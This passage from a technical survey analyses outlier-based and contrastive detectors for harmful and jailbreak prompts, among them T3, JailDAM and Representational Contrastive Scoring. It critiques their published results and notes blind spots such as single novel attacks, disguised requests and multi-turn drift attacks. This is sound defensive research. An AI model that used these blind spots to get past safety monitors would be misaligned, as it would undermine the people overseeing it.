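kNN distance applies the same yardstick everywhere, which is awkward when some clusters are much tighter than others. A shop's chatbot might receive thousands of nearly identical questions about refunds and a thin scatter of everything else. Local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

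Write $N_k(h)$ for the $k$ reference points nearest to $h$, and $r_k(o)$ for the distance from a reference point $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. Then

$$\rho_k(h)=\Big[\tfrac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(h)}\max\{r_k(o),\lVert h-o\rVert\}\Big]^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{LOF}_k(h)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(h)}\frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(h)}.$$

The first quantity is a local density, and its maximum term prevents very small distances from making it extremely large. An ordinary point has an LOF near 1.

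For example, let one cluster consist of points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and another of points at 10, 11 and 12, with $k=2$. A new point at 1.2 has a kNN distance of 1.1 and a new point at 13 has one of 2, so kNN ranks the point at 13 as more suspicious. LOF reverses the ranking, giving 6.1 to the point at 1.2 and 1.2 to the point at 13. The point at 1.2 is much farther from its neighbours than they are from each other, while the point at 13 fits the spacing of its cluster. LOF's drawback is that an unusually worded refund question can trigger an alarm just because the other refund questions are so alike.

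Ganguly and colleagues used the local outlier factor (LOF) as one of their comparison methods on computer-generated pictures of golden retrievers. It marked 28% to 41% of the pictures as outliers, and the rate had little relation to how much of the original photograph the generator had changed.

### Mixtures and one-class support vector machines

A Gaussian mixture gives each of $M$ clusters a weight $\pi_m$, a mean and a covariance, and scores a prompt by how improbable it is under all of them together:

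$$s(h)=-\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_m,\Sigma_m).$$

The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between assigning each point to the clusters in proportion to how well they fit it and re-estimating the clusters. The clusters can share one covariance matrix so that fitting them takes less data. Ganguly and colleagues tried such a mixture with eight clusters on 1,024-dimensional prompt embeddings. On each of twelve harmful sets, its AUROC was within 0.004 of that of plain Mahalanobis distance, presumably because the clean prompts don't fall into a few well-separated groups.

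A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the clean data without estimating a density. Its score depends on a weighted sum of similarities to selected reference points,

$$s(h)=\rho-\sum_i\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2},$$

and a prompt with a positive score lies outside the boundary. Training chooses the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, most of which usually come out as zero. The points with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and the detector can discard the rest. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, who described the method in 2001, control it with a parameter $\nu$ between 0 and 1. It caps the share of training points outside the boundary and is also the minimum share that become support vectors. With 40,000 clean prompts and $\nu=0.1$, at most 4,000 fall outside and at least 4,000 stay in memory. The other parameter, $\gamma$, sets how quickly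 similarity fades with distance. If it is too large, the boundary breaks up into small islands around individual prompts.

### Data depth and TRUSTED

Data depth measures how central a point is by rank instead of distance. In one dimension, a point's depth is the share of clean points on its emptier side. The median has a depth of about 0.5, and anything beyond the most extreme clean point has a depth of 0. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, use a version for many dimensions that averages this quantity over $P$ random directions $u_p$:

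$$D(h)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\min\{F_p(u_p\cdot h),\,1-F_p(u_p\cdot h)\}.$$

Here $F_p(t)$ is the share of clean points whose projection onto $u_p$ is at most $t$. The formula doesn't require estimating or inverting a covariance matrix.

TRUSTED detects unfamiliar inputs to text classifiers. It averages an input's vectors over all layers, computes the depth of that average among the training texts of the predicted class, and flags the input if the depth is low. The tests used BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on film reviews, newsgroup posts or short questions, with text from other collections as the unfamiliar input. Over 1,440 combinations of model, data, random seed and training length, TRUSTED had an average AUROC of 0.970, with a standard deviation of 0.040. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer averaged 0.938, with a standard deviation of 0.098. Average FPR@95 was 15.4%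 for TRUSTED and 19.8% for Mahalanobis distance, but both varied by around 20 points from one combination to the next.

TRUSTED did better than Mahalanobis distance when the training data was SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, with an AUROC of 0.938 against 0.863. With TREC, the set of questions, Mahalanobis distance did better, and its FPR@95 was 4.4% against 12.2% for TRUSTED.

The average gain came from combining data depth with layer averaging. On the last layer alone, depth had an AUROC of 0.926, slightly worse than Mahalanobis distance, and an FPR@95 of 37.8%. When Colombo and colleagues averaged the layers, depth improved, while the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.812. They suggest that averaged vectors fit a Gaussian badly, which would hurt only the Mahalanobis score.

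Depth needs no Gaussian, but it still assumes a single centre. In the six-point example, half the clean points lie on each side of 0, so the empty spot between the clusters gets the highest possible depth. TRUSTED mostly avoids this by treating each class separately, which isn't possible with unlabelled prompts. Random directions also respond weakly to a deviation along one narrow direction, the kind that Mahalanobis distance magnifies. (LAROUSSE, a detector for word-substitution attacks, uses a related depth.)

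### Memory and computation

The costs below assume 40,000 reference prompts with 1,024 numbers each, at four bytes per number.

| Score | What the detector stores | Memory | Multiplications per new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One mean and inverse covariance | 4 MB | 1 million |
| Mixture, 8 separate covariances | Eight of each | 34 MB | 8 million |
| One-class SVM | 4,000 support vectors | 16 MB | 4 million |
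| kNN, exact search | All reference vectors | 164 MB | 41 million |
| LOF | The same, plus two numbers per vector | 164 MB | 41 million |
| Depth, 1,000 directions | Directions and sorted projections | 164 MB | 1 million |

Setting up LOF also requires computing about 800 million distances, one for each pair of reference prompts. Colombo and colleagues state that the computation needed for depth is proportional to $P\cdot n\cdot d$, where $n$ is the number of reference points. Projecting and sorting the reference set in advance reduces the work for each new prompt to $P\cdot d$ multiplications and one lookup per direction.

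The search takes little compute compared with producing the representation. An embedding model with 600 million parameters needs several hundred million multiplications for every token it reads. If the detector instead uses hidden states that the chat model already computes, the search accounts for nearly all the extra compute.

### Trust The Typical

Trust The Typical (T3), which Ganguly and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, is a neighbour-based prompt detector that adapts the method of *Forte* from images to text. T3 embeds each prompt with three models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each vector to length 1. For such vectors $\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2(1-\cos(x,y))$, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank neighbours identically.

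T3 then computes four statistics in each of the three spaces. Let $X$ be the $m$ reference prompts and $Y$ the batch of $n$ prompts under test, and let $r_k(z;Z)$ be the distance from $z$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the set $Z$. For a test prompt $y$:

- *Precision* is 1 if $y$ lies within $r_k(x;X)$ of at least one reference prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of reference prompts for which this holds, divided by $km$.
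- *Recall* is the share of reference prompts that lie within $r_k(y;Y)$ of $y$.
- *Coverage* is 1 if there is at least one such reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

The names come from research on image generators and are largely unrelated to the precision and recall of a detector. Precision and density are computed by placing a ball around each reference prompt and checking whether the new prompt falls inside. In the six-point example with $k=2$, the balls have radii of 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The prompt at 5.5 lies in three of them, so its precision is 1 and its density is $3/12=0.25$. The prompt at 0 lies in none, so both statistics are 0.

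Four statistics from each of three models give twelve numbers per prompt. To learn how these numbers are distributed for safe prompts, T3 splits the safe prompts into halves and treats one half as $X$ and the other as $Y$. It fits a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the resulting vectors and scores a new prompt by how poorly its vector fits. This stage uses no harmful examples. The mixture also mostly avoids the covariance problem, since a covariance matrix in twelve dimensions has only 78 distinct entries.

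Using several models together clearly improved detection on images. Ganguly and colleagues used ordinary cars as the familiar class and other vehicles, such as fire engines, as the unfamiliar one. Single models had an FPR@95 of 61% to 79%, while all three together had 29%. For T3, they also tried replacing the balls with ellipsoids fitted to each point's neighbourhood, in effect a local Mahalanobis distance. In high dimensions the ellipsoids became extremely elongated, and detection fell to near chance.

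### What the rest of the batch does to a score

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch. A prompt that arrives alone has no neighbours in $Y$, so neither statistic can be computed for it.

In a batch of several prompts, a prompt's recall and coverage depend on the other prompts. Suppose the odd prompt at 0 arrives with two near-copies of itself, at $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The distance to its second neighbour in the batch is 0.1, no reference prompt lies that close, and recall and coverage are both 0. Now suppose it arrives with four ordinary prompts at $-5.2$, $-4.4$, $4.6$ and $5.3$. The distance to its second neighbour is now 4.6, and the reference prompts at $-4$ and $4$ lie within that distance. Coverage is 1 and recall is $2/6$, or 0.33, compared with an expected recall of $k/n=0.4$ for a clean batch of this size. On these two of the four statistics, the same prompt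 looks abnormal in the first batch and normal in the second.

This also happens at realistic sizes. If a single attack arrives among clean traffic, its neighbours in the batch are clean prompts. A ball large enough to reach $k$ of them also contains roughly the usual share of the clean reference prompts, however unusual the attack is. Recall and coverage detect *groups* of prompts that are closer to one another than to the reference set.

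Ganguly and colleagues prove that average coverage falls whenever the test prompts follow a different distribution from the safe ones. Let $q(y)$ be the density of safe prompts at $y$ divided by the density of test prompts there, and let $\lambda=m/n$. As both sets grow, average coverage tends to

$$1-\mathbb E\big[e^{-\lambda k\,q(y)}\big],$$

which is largest when $q=1$ everywhere. With $\lambda=1$ and $k=2$, coverage is 0.86 for a clean batch and 0.39 in a region where safe prompts are only a quarter as dense as test prompts. But the proof lets $n$ grow without limit, so every harmful prompt eventually has $k$ close neighbours of its own kind. It gives no guarantee for a single attack in a small batch.

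Measuring the radius against the reference set would make the score independent of the batch, but both statistics would then be the same for every prompt. Exactly $k$ of the $m$ reference prompts lie within $r_k(y;X)$ of $y$, so recall would always be $k/m$ and coverage always 1. Ganguly and colleagues use this definition in a proof in the appendix of *Forte*. They correctly derive a coverage of 1 for familiar data, but then state that coverage is near 0 for unfamiliar data, when the same argument shows that it is also 1.

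The expected recall of a clean prompt also depends on batch size. With $k=5$, it is 0.16 in a batch of 32 and 0.0003 in a batch of 15,000, so a density model fitted at one size would classify clean prompts as abnormal at the other.

An ablation by Ganguly and colleagues indicates how much these two statistics contribute. On four harmful sets, the FPR@95 was 0.1% to 1.6% for the full method, 0.1% to 3.9% with only recall and coverage, and 21% to 35% with only precision and density, the version that can score one prompt at a time. *Forte* argues that the dependence on a batch is usually harmless because production traffic is a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. That is true, but if harmful prompts are rare and unlike one another, the mixture contains few groups to detect. T3's FPR@95 on them would then probably be closer to the 21% to 35% range.

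### Results on twelve harmful sets

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the T3 paper as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures they report are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts missed when 95% of safe prompts pass. Research on OOD detection often uses this second convention, and lower is better under both. Their test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, used 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. T3's 22.17% on this test is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. Every figure for the HarmBench set is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits 200 harmful prompts but would be an unlikely coincidence with 15,000 safe ones.

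The table gives the range between T3's two versions, one with the mixture and one with the one-class SVM. For comparison, it also gives the AUROC of two plain distances on embeddings from one of the three models.

| Harmful set | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, kNN | AUROC, T3 | FPR@95 as published, T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.726 | 0.803 | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% |
| Davidson | 0.629 | 0.772 | 0.987–0.991 | 3.5–3.7% |
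| HatEval | 0.701 | 0.837 | 0.981–0.990 | 4.1–4.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.626 | 0.804 | 0.928–0.968 | 16.7–18.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.623 | 0.800 | 0.925–0.968 | 17.2–20.8% |
| HASOC | 0.670 | 0.831 | 0.920–0.963 | 18.6–20.2% |
| AdvBench | 0.272 | 0.425 | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.672 | 0.759–0.862 | 45.4–53.6% |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.560 | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% |
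| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.379 | 0.759–0.828 | 59.0–68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.608–0.728 | 78.5–87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.229 | 0.450 | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% |

T3 did better than plain distances on every set and was very good on hateful and offensive posts. Its results on harmful requests to chatbots ranged from good to hardly useful. On HarmBench, a version of the guard model Llama Guard 3 missed 36%, a much smaller share than either version of T3 missed. The T3 version with a one-class SVM was better on JailbreakBench and the one with a mixture was better on BeaverTails, each by more than 0.1 in AUROC, and an operator without harmful examples can't tell which to use. Each result comes from a single random seed, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

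T3's results also depend on the embeddings. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the first six tests with larger embedding models, its FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from about 2% to between 31% and 41% with 4 billion parameters, and to between 28% and 40% with 8 billion. They present this as a success because the competing OOD methods remained far worse, but the increase doesn't fit well with their remark that performance stayed strong whichever embedding models they used.

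On OR-Bench, T3 had an AUROC of 0.911 to 0.934. This is good evidence that it can separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound similar, but its reference set was 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench itself. A deployed detector would need a comparable collection of its own borderline prompts. If the published FPR@95 is a miss rate, the false alarm rate was fixed at 5% by construction, so the result doesn't support the paper's claim of 75% fewer needless refusals.

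### Speed and sample size

T3 needs few safe examples. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with 1,000, and 500 were enough for a high AUROC on most benchmarks.

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to check answers as the model wrote them. With a check about every 20 tokens in batches of 32, generating answers to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with the checks and 6.34 without them, an increase of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, the time rose from 38.01 seconds to 40.29, or 6%. Most of T3's work ran while the graphics processor would otherwise have been idle. The protected model, OPT-125M, is tiny by current standards, and T3's three embedding models together are roughly twelve times its size. The test used only 1,000 reference prompts and did not measure detection.

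When used to check finished answers, T3 took 60 to 156 milliseconds per batch of 8 to 64 texts. DuoGuard, a small guard model, took 41 to 108 milliseconds, and Llama Guard took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds on batches of up to 32.

### Is harm atypical?

T3 depends on the claim that harmful prompts are atypical of safe use, but most of its best results come from tests in which the harmful texts were atypical for other reasons too. The safe texts were instructions and questions to an assistant, while the harmful texts were tweets (OffensEval, Davidson and HatEval), social-media posts (HASOC), comments on news sites (CivilComments) and sentence openings from web pages (RealToxicityPrompts). A detector that only recognised whether a text was an instruction would do well on all six. Scoring harmless tweets and comments as well would control for this. Davidson and CivilComments both contain plenty of these,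 but the safe side of the test included none.

The tests on specialised fields and other languages have the same gap. T3 had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about code and human resources, but the safe prompts were general instructions, not harmless prompts about those subjects. Across 14 languages, the AUROC of the SVM version on toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has the same geometric signature in every language, but T3 could also get these scores by detecting the genre or language of the toxic prompts. Without harmless prompts from the same source in each language, the test can't separate the two explanations. Feng and colleagues' guard with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations, yet it would have scored very well in a test where all the Swahili conversations were harmful.

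On WildGuardMix, the dataset built for the guard model WildGuard, T3 had an AUROC of 0.862 to 0.897. The test treated a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial". Flagging a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak therefore counted as a correct detection, so the score partly reflects how well T3 recognises that style.

The most direct test on disguised prompts used HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 and apparently missed 2 of 46 prompts. This is a good sign, but the sample is so small that each prompt changes the detection rate by 2.2 percentage points. All 46 prompts also came from one rewriting method, which tends to make them resemble one another, and recall and coverage make similar prompts easier to detect.

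Ganguly and colleagues also report a failure on hh-rlhf, a collection of human judgements on pairs of chatbot answers. They treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected answers as harmful, and every method they tried scored about 0.5. They explain that the "safe" answers contain a lot of profanity and that the two answers in a pair are often nearly identical. They conclude that the method needs a well-curated reference set. Yet an appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of four equal sources of safe prompts for the toxicity and jailbreak tests, while the main text names only the other three and states that the safe data contain nothing toxic.

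This may help explain a contradiction in the paper. In one figure, plain Mahalanobis distance separates toxic from safe text with an AUROC of 0.944, but in the tables it scores 0.62 to 0.73 on the toxicity sets. The safe texts in the figure apparently come only from Alpaca, a uniform collection of short instructions. The tables use the broader mixture, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover all of hh-rlhf will also include many insults.

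The *relative* Mahalanobis distance also does badly in the tables. Its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.65 on the toxicity sets, lower than that of the plain distance on each of them. On the other sets it was 0.36 to 0.48, slightly higher than that of the plain distance on all but JailbreakBench. The reason is clear from the appendix. The safe prompts had no classes, so Ganguly and colleagues fitted the "class" Gaussian to a random subset of them and the background Gaussian to all of them. Both Gaussians therefore estimate the same distribution, and the difference between the two distances is mostly estimation error. The low scores are almost no evidence of how the method would perform with a proper background.

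The chatbot requests in the lower half of the table are a fairer test, because both the safe and the unsafe prompts are things that people might ask an assistant. The hardest set is XSTest, where T3's AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68. XSTest pairs unsafe questions with similarly worded safe ones, but the safe prompts in this test came from the general instruction collections, so T3 scored this low without having to tell the paired questions apart.

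The plain distances in the same rows contradict the claim. Mahalanobis distance scored below 0.5 on five of the six sets, and kNN did on four. On those sets, a typical harmful request was closer to the reference set in that embedding space than a typical safe prompt was. This is probably because many harmful requests in these benchmarks are short, plain sentences, while the safe collections also contain long passages, code and odd conversations. T3 reversed the order most strongly on AdvBench, where kNN scored 0.425 and T3 about 0.96. Many AdvBench requests differ by only a few words, so they have close neighbours in a test batch. The ablation left AdvBench out, so it is unknown how well T3 would recognise the same requests one at a time.

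## Margins between clean and harmful clusters

A one-class score rises for any prompt that is unlike the reference set, whether the prompt is an attack or a harmless question on a subject the set lacks. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* by re-testing JailDAM, a 2025 jailbreak detector for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. JailDAM trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on benign prompts only, and flags any prompt that the network reconstructs badly. The reconstruction error works like a distance, though it isn't literally one, because it is small for inputs that resemble the training data and tends to grow as inputs become less similar to it.

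Hua and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet, a collection of ordinary questions about images. They first tested it on the other 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. They then kept the same network and added two kinds of harmless prompts absent from its training data: questions about medical images and plain text instructions.

| Benign prompts in the test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
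|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| MM-Vet, medical questions and text instructions | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

Precision here is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. Some of its fall comes from adding harmless prompts to the test, which lowers precision even if the detector flags the same share of them as before. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless prompts to attacks, so its fall is better evidence that the detector separates the two less well. The medical questions caused most of the decline. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for the held-out MM-Vet questions and 0.158 for the attacks, so a typical question about a medical image looked slightly more suspicious than a typical attack.

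The original test was also very easy. In a similar test, with MM-Vet as the clean set and three collections of attacks as the harmful set, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955. A plain Mahalanobis distance on hidden states of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, reached 0.994 with only 414 reference prompts. As in several of the T3 tests, part of this success may come from recognising the source of the clean prompts.

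Adding medical questions to the reference set would fix this case but not the next unfamiliar subject. Li and colleagues explain more generally why clean data are not enough. Only a few directions in a representation separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the best ones depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, so they can't be identified from clean data alone. Contrastive scores get some of the missing information from known harmful prompts.

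### Three prompts, two scores

In its simplest form, the contrastive score is the margin

$$s(h)=D_{\text{clean}}(h)-D_{\text{harm}}(h),$$

which is positive when a prompt is closer to the harmful cluster than to the clean one.

Suppose the clean cluster has its mean at $(0,0)$ and the harmful cluster at $(4,0)$, both with unit covariance, so Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance are the same. A one-class detector flags every prompt more than 3 from the clean mean, and a contrastive detector flags every prompt with a margin above 0. Both detectors flag a familiar kind of attack near $(4,0)$, but three other prompts are harder to classify.

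| Prompt | Position | Distance to clean mean | Distance to harmful mean | One-class score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless novelty | $(0,5)$ | 5 | 6.4 | Flagged | −1.4, passed |
| New kind of attack | $(-5,0)$ | 5 | 9 | Flagged | −4, passed |
| Harmful prompt that looks ordinary | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 3 | Passed | −2, passed |

The margin removes the false alarm at $(0,5)$ but misses the attack at $(-5,0)$, which the one-class score detected. Both prompts are equally far from the clean mean and even farther from the known harmful prompts, so the margin accepts both, which is correct for the first only because it happens to be harmless. Switching to a margin therefore helps if most unfamiliar prompts are harmless and new attacks tend to resemble old ones. Neither score detects the prompt at $(1,0)$, and detecting it would require a representation that places it elsewhere.

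### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Hua and colleagues built a detector, Representational Contrastive Scoring, around the margins between clean and harmful clusters. It uses the last-token hidden state of the protected model, so it can stop a prompt before the model starts to answer.

The first step is to choose a layer. For this they use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of prompts that are nearly identical in wording although only one of the two is harmful. One pair asks how to "snipe" bargains on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there. Since the two prompts share a topic and a style, a layer that separates them probably encodes something about harm. Hua and colleagues compute three measures of separation at each layer:

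- the width of the gap that a linear support vector machine can place between the harmful and harmless prompts;
- the silhouette score, which averages $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all prompts, where $a$ is a prompt's mean distance to its own group and $b$ its mean distance to the other group;
- the distance between the two group means, divided by the average distance within groups.

Each layer's score is the average of the three measures after rescaling. The highest-scoring layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL, another open vision-language model. Across layers, the score correlated with how well the finished detector worked (coefficient above 0.8).

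The second step trains a small three-layer network $g$ that turns the hidden state, 4,096 numbers in LLaVA, into a vector $z=g(h)$ of 256 numbers. Training minimises

$$\alpha\Big[\sum_{\text{same set}}\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert+\sum_{\text{different sets}}\max(0,\,m_d-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert)\Big]+\beta\,\max(0,\,m_s-\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{harm}}\rVert).$$

The first sum pulls together prompts from the same dataset. The second pushes apart prompts from different datasets if they are closer than $m_d$, and the last term separates the overall clean and harmful means until they are $m_s$ apart. The weights are $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$.

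With the Mahalanobis margin on LLaVA's layer 16, this projection raised the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.986 and accuracy from 79.1% to 91.0%. Both parts of the objective were needed, since the AUROC was 0.924 with $\alpha$ set to zero and 0.906 with $\beta$ set to zero, both worse than with no projection. On InternVL3, a third model, the projection raised accuracy from 50.6%, about chance, to 88.7%. Much of the detector's accuracy therefore comes from a network trained on labelled harmful prompts, with distances computed only afterwards, which makes the detector more similar to a probe than its formulas suggest.

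The third step computes the margin, in one of two ways. *Mahalanobis contrastive detection* fits a separate Gaussian to every training dataset, with shrinkage because the smallest has only 150 prompts, and compares the nearest clean dataset with the nearest harmful one:

$$s(z)=\min_{c\,\in\,\text{clean}}D(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)-\min_{m\,\in\,\text{harmful}}D(z;\mu_m,\Sigma_m).$$

*K-nearest contrastive detection* scales all vectors to length 1 and compares distances to the $k$-th neighbour on each side, with $k=50$:

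$$s(z)=\lVert z-z^{\text{clean}}_{(k)}\rVert-\lVert z-z^{\text{harm}}_{(k)}\rVert.$$

On LLaVA, the projection and score together lengthened one pass through the model by 4.0% in the neighbour version and 5.5% in the Mahalanobis version.

### The margin as a likelihood ratio

Hua and colleagues justify subtracting the two distances with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most harmful prompts flags those with the highest likelihood ratio

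$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{p(z\mid\text{harmful})}{p(z\mid\text{clean})}.$$

A one-class score estimates only the denominator. If the clean and the harmful prompts each follow a single Gaussian, then

$$\log\Lambda(z)=\tfrac12\big[D_{\text{clean}}^2(z)-D_{\text{harm}}^2(z)\big]+\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\det\Sigma_{\text{harm}}}.$$

The exact ratio depends on *squared* distances, whereas the detector subtracts the distances themselves. Hua and colleagues state that the two are monotonically related, meaning that they would rank all prompts in the same order, but this is not so. In the three-point example, the log-likelihood ratio is $-8$ at $(0,5)$, $-28$ at $(-5,0)$ and $-4$ at $(1,0)$. By this measure the harmful prompt at $(1,0)$ is the most suspicious of the three. The margin instead ranks the harmless novelty at $(0,5)$ highest, with $-1.4$ against $-2$. The two always have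 the same sign when the covariances are equal, because

$$D_{\text{clean}}^2-D_{\text{harm}}^2=(D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{harm}})(D_{\text{clean}}+D_{\text{harm}}).$$

They therefore agree at a threshold of zero but can disagree at any other. An operator who lowered the margin threshold to catch the prompt at $(1,0)$ would flag the one at $(0,5)$ first.

The detector leaves out the determinant term. If each side has only one cluster, the term is constant, so omitting it only shifts the threshold. With several clusters, the term can change which one fits a prompt best.

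The neighbour version has a similar gap. If $r$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour among $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density is proportional to $k/(n r^d)$. With equally many clean and harmful examples, this gives

$$\log\Lambda(z)\approx d\,\log\frac{r_{\text{clean}}}{r_{\text{harm}}},$$

which depends on the ratio of the two distances, not on their difference. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.1 have a ratio of 2 and a difference of 0.1, while 1.0 and 0.8 have a ratio of only 1.25 but a difference of 0.2. The detector would rank the second prompt as more suspicious and the likelihood ratio would rank the first.

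Both margins are still reasonable approximations, and it is easy to test whether squaring would help. A more serious limit is that the lemma guarantees the best detector only for attacks that follow the same distribution as the known harmful examples. Even the exact ratio gives the new attack at $(-5,0)$ a very low score.

### Results on attacks held out of training

The main test by Hua and colleagues was much harder than JailDAM's original one. They trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious prompts, and all but one of the test datasets were absent from training. The benign test prompts were questions about photographs from VizWiz and harmless texts from XSTest and FigTxt. The harmful prompts included other texts from XSTest and FigTxt, attacks that used manipulated images, and attacks from JailbreakV-28K, the exception. The training data included two of JailbreakV-28K's three families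 of attacks, and the test used only the third, FigStep, which hides the harmful request in an image of text. Hua and colleagues repeated everything 20 times with different random seeds.

The table shows means and standard deviations over those runs for the layer where the Mahalanobis version had its best AUROC. Hua and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out training data to maximise a combination of balanced accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

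| Model and layer | Margin | AUROC | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 16 | Mahalanobis | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 97.2% ± 1.1 | 15.2% ± 5.2 |
| LLaVA, 16 | 50th neighbour | 0.977 ± 0.009 | 94.1% ± 3.6 | 10.1% ± 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 22 | Mahalanobis | 0.981 ± 0.006 | 98.2% ± 0.8 | 24.2% ± 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 22 | 50th neighbour | 0.961 ± 0.018 | 96.3% ± 1.7 | 18.7% ± 5.2 |
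| InternVL3, 21 | Mahalanobis | 0.962 ± 0.006 | 95.2% ± 0.6 | 17.0% ± 2.7 |
| InternVL3, 21 | 50th neighbour | 0.926 ± 0.041 | 97.5% ± 1.4 | 15.5% ± 4.1 |

These AUROCs are good for attacks and benign prompts from mostly unfamiliar sources, but the false-alarm rates are far too high for everyday use. Across the reported layers, the average false-alarm rate was between 10% and 25%. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, only about 6% of the prompts flagged by the Mahalanobis version on LLaVA would be attacks.

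Much of the problem seems to be the threshold. For the Mahalanobis version on LLaVA, the AUROC hardly changed between runs, but the false-alarm rate had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points and was 2.8% in the best run. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation to the projection, which has about a million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 prompts. They argue that because the AUROC is so high, an operator could set the threshold for a false-alarm rate below 1% and still catch most attacks. That may be true, but they don't report recall at such a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that recall would be high there.

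JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.789 on this test. Hua and colleagues also built a contrastive version, which added a second autoencoder trained on malicious prompts and used the difference between the two reconstruction errors as the score. It had an AUROC of 0.915. This is the cleanest evidence for the contrastive idea, since both versions used the same embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose model for images and text. The gain came mostly from catching more attacks, 93.4% instead of 70.6%, while false alarms fell from 27.1% to 24.4%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe trained on the same hidden states and prompts, which would show whether measuring distances improves on learning a boundary.

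SafeMTData is a set of multi-turn attacks in which each request looks harmless but the conversation drifts towards a malicious goal. When the detector was trained without such attacks, it caught only 11.2% of them. With 5 to 10 examples in the training data, it caught most of them, and its results on the other datasets stayed about the same.

At first these attacks resembled the prompt at $(1,0)$, which is harmful but close to the clean cluster. The hidden states must have contained a difference between the attacks and clean prompts that the original projection ignored, because otherwise a few examples would not have helped. In the two-dimensional example, a new harmful cluster centred on $(1,0)$ would move the boundary to 0.5 on the horizontal axis, and the detector would then flag 31% of clean prompts. Adding examples of the real attacks caused no comparable rise in false positives.

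Hua and colleagues explain the quick recovery with a bound on how many examples it takes to estimate a harmful cluster's mean and covariance. The bound is $44C$ examples, where $C$ is a constant they did not measure, and it matches the experiment only if $C$ is about 0.1 to 0.3. The bound also can't explain why the neighbour version recovered. With $k=50$, ten new examples are too few to supply a nearby 50th neighbour, so that recovery probably came from retraining the projection.

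### Prototypes at several layers

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, apply the contrastive idea to text-only chat models without a learned projection. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) takes the last token's hidden state at every layer and computes a mean, or prototype, for safe prompts and another for harmful prompts. Both share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With a shared covariance, the terms that are quadratic in $h$ cancel, and half the difference of the squared distances is

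$$\tfrac12\big[D_{\text{safe}}^2(h)-D_{\text{harm}}^2(h)\big]=(\mu_{\text{harm}}-\mu_{\text{safe}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+b,$$

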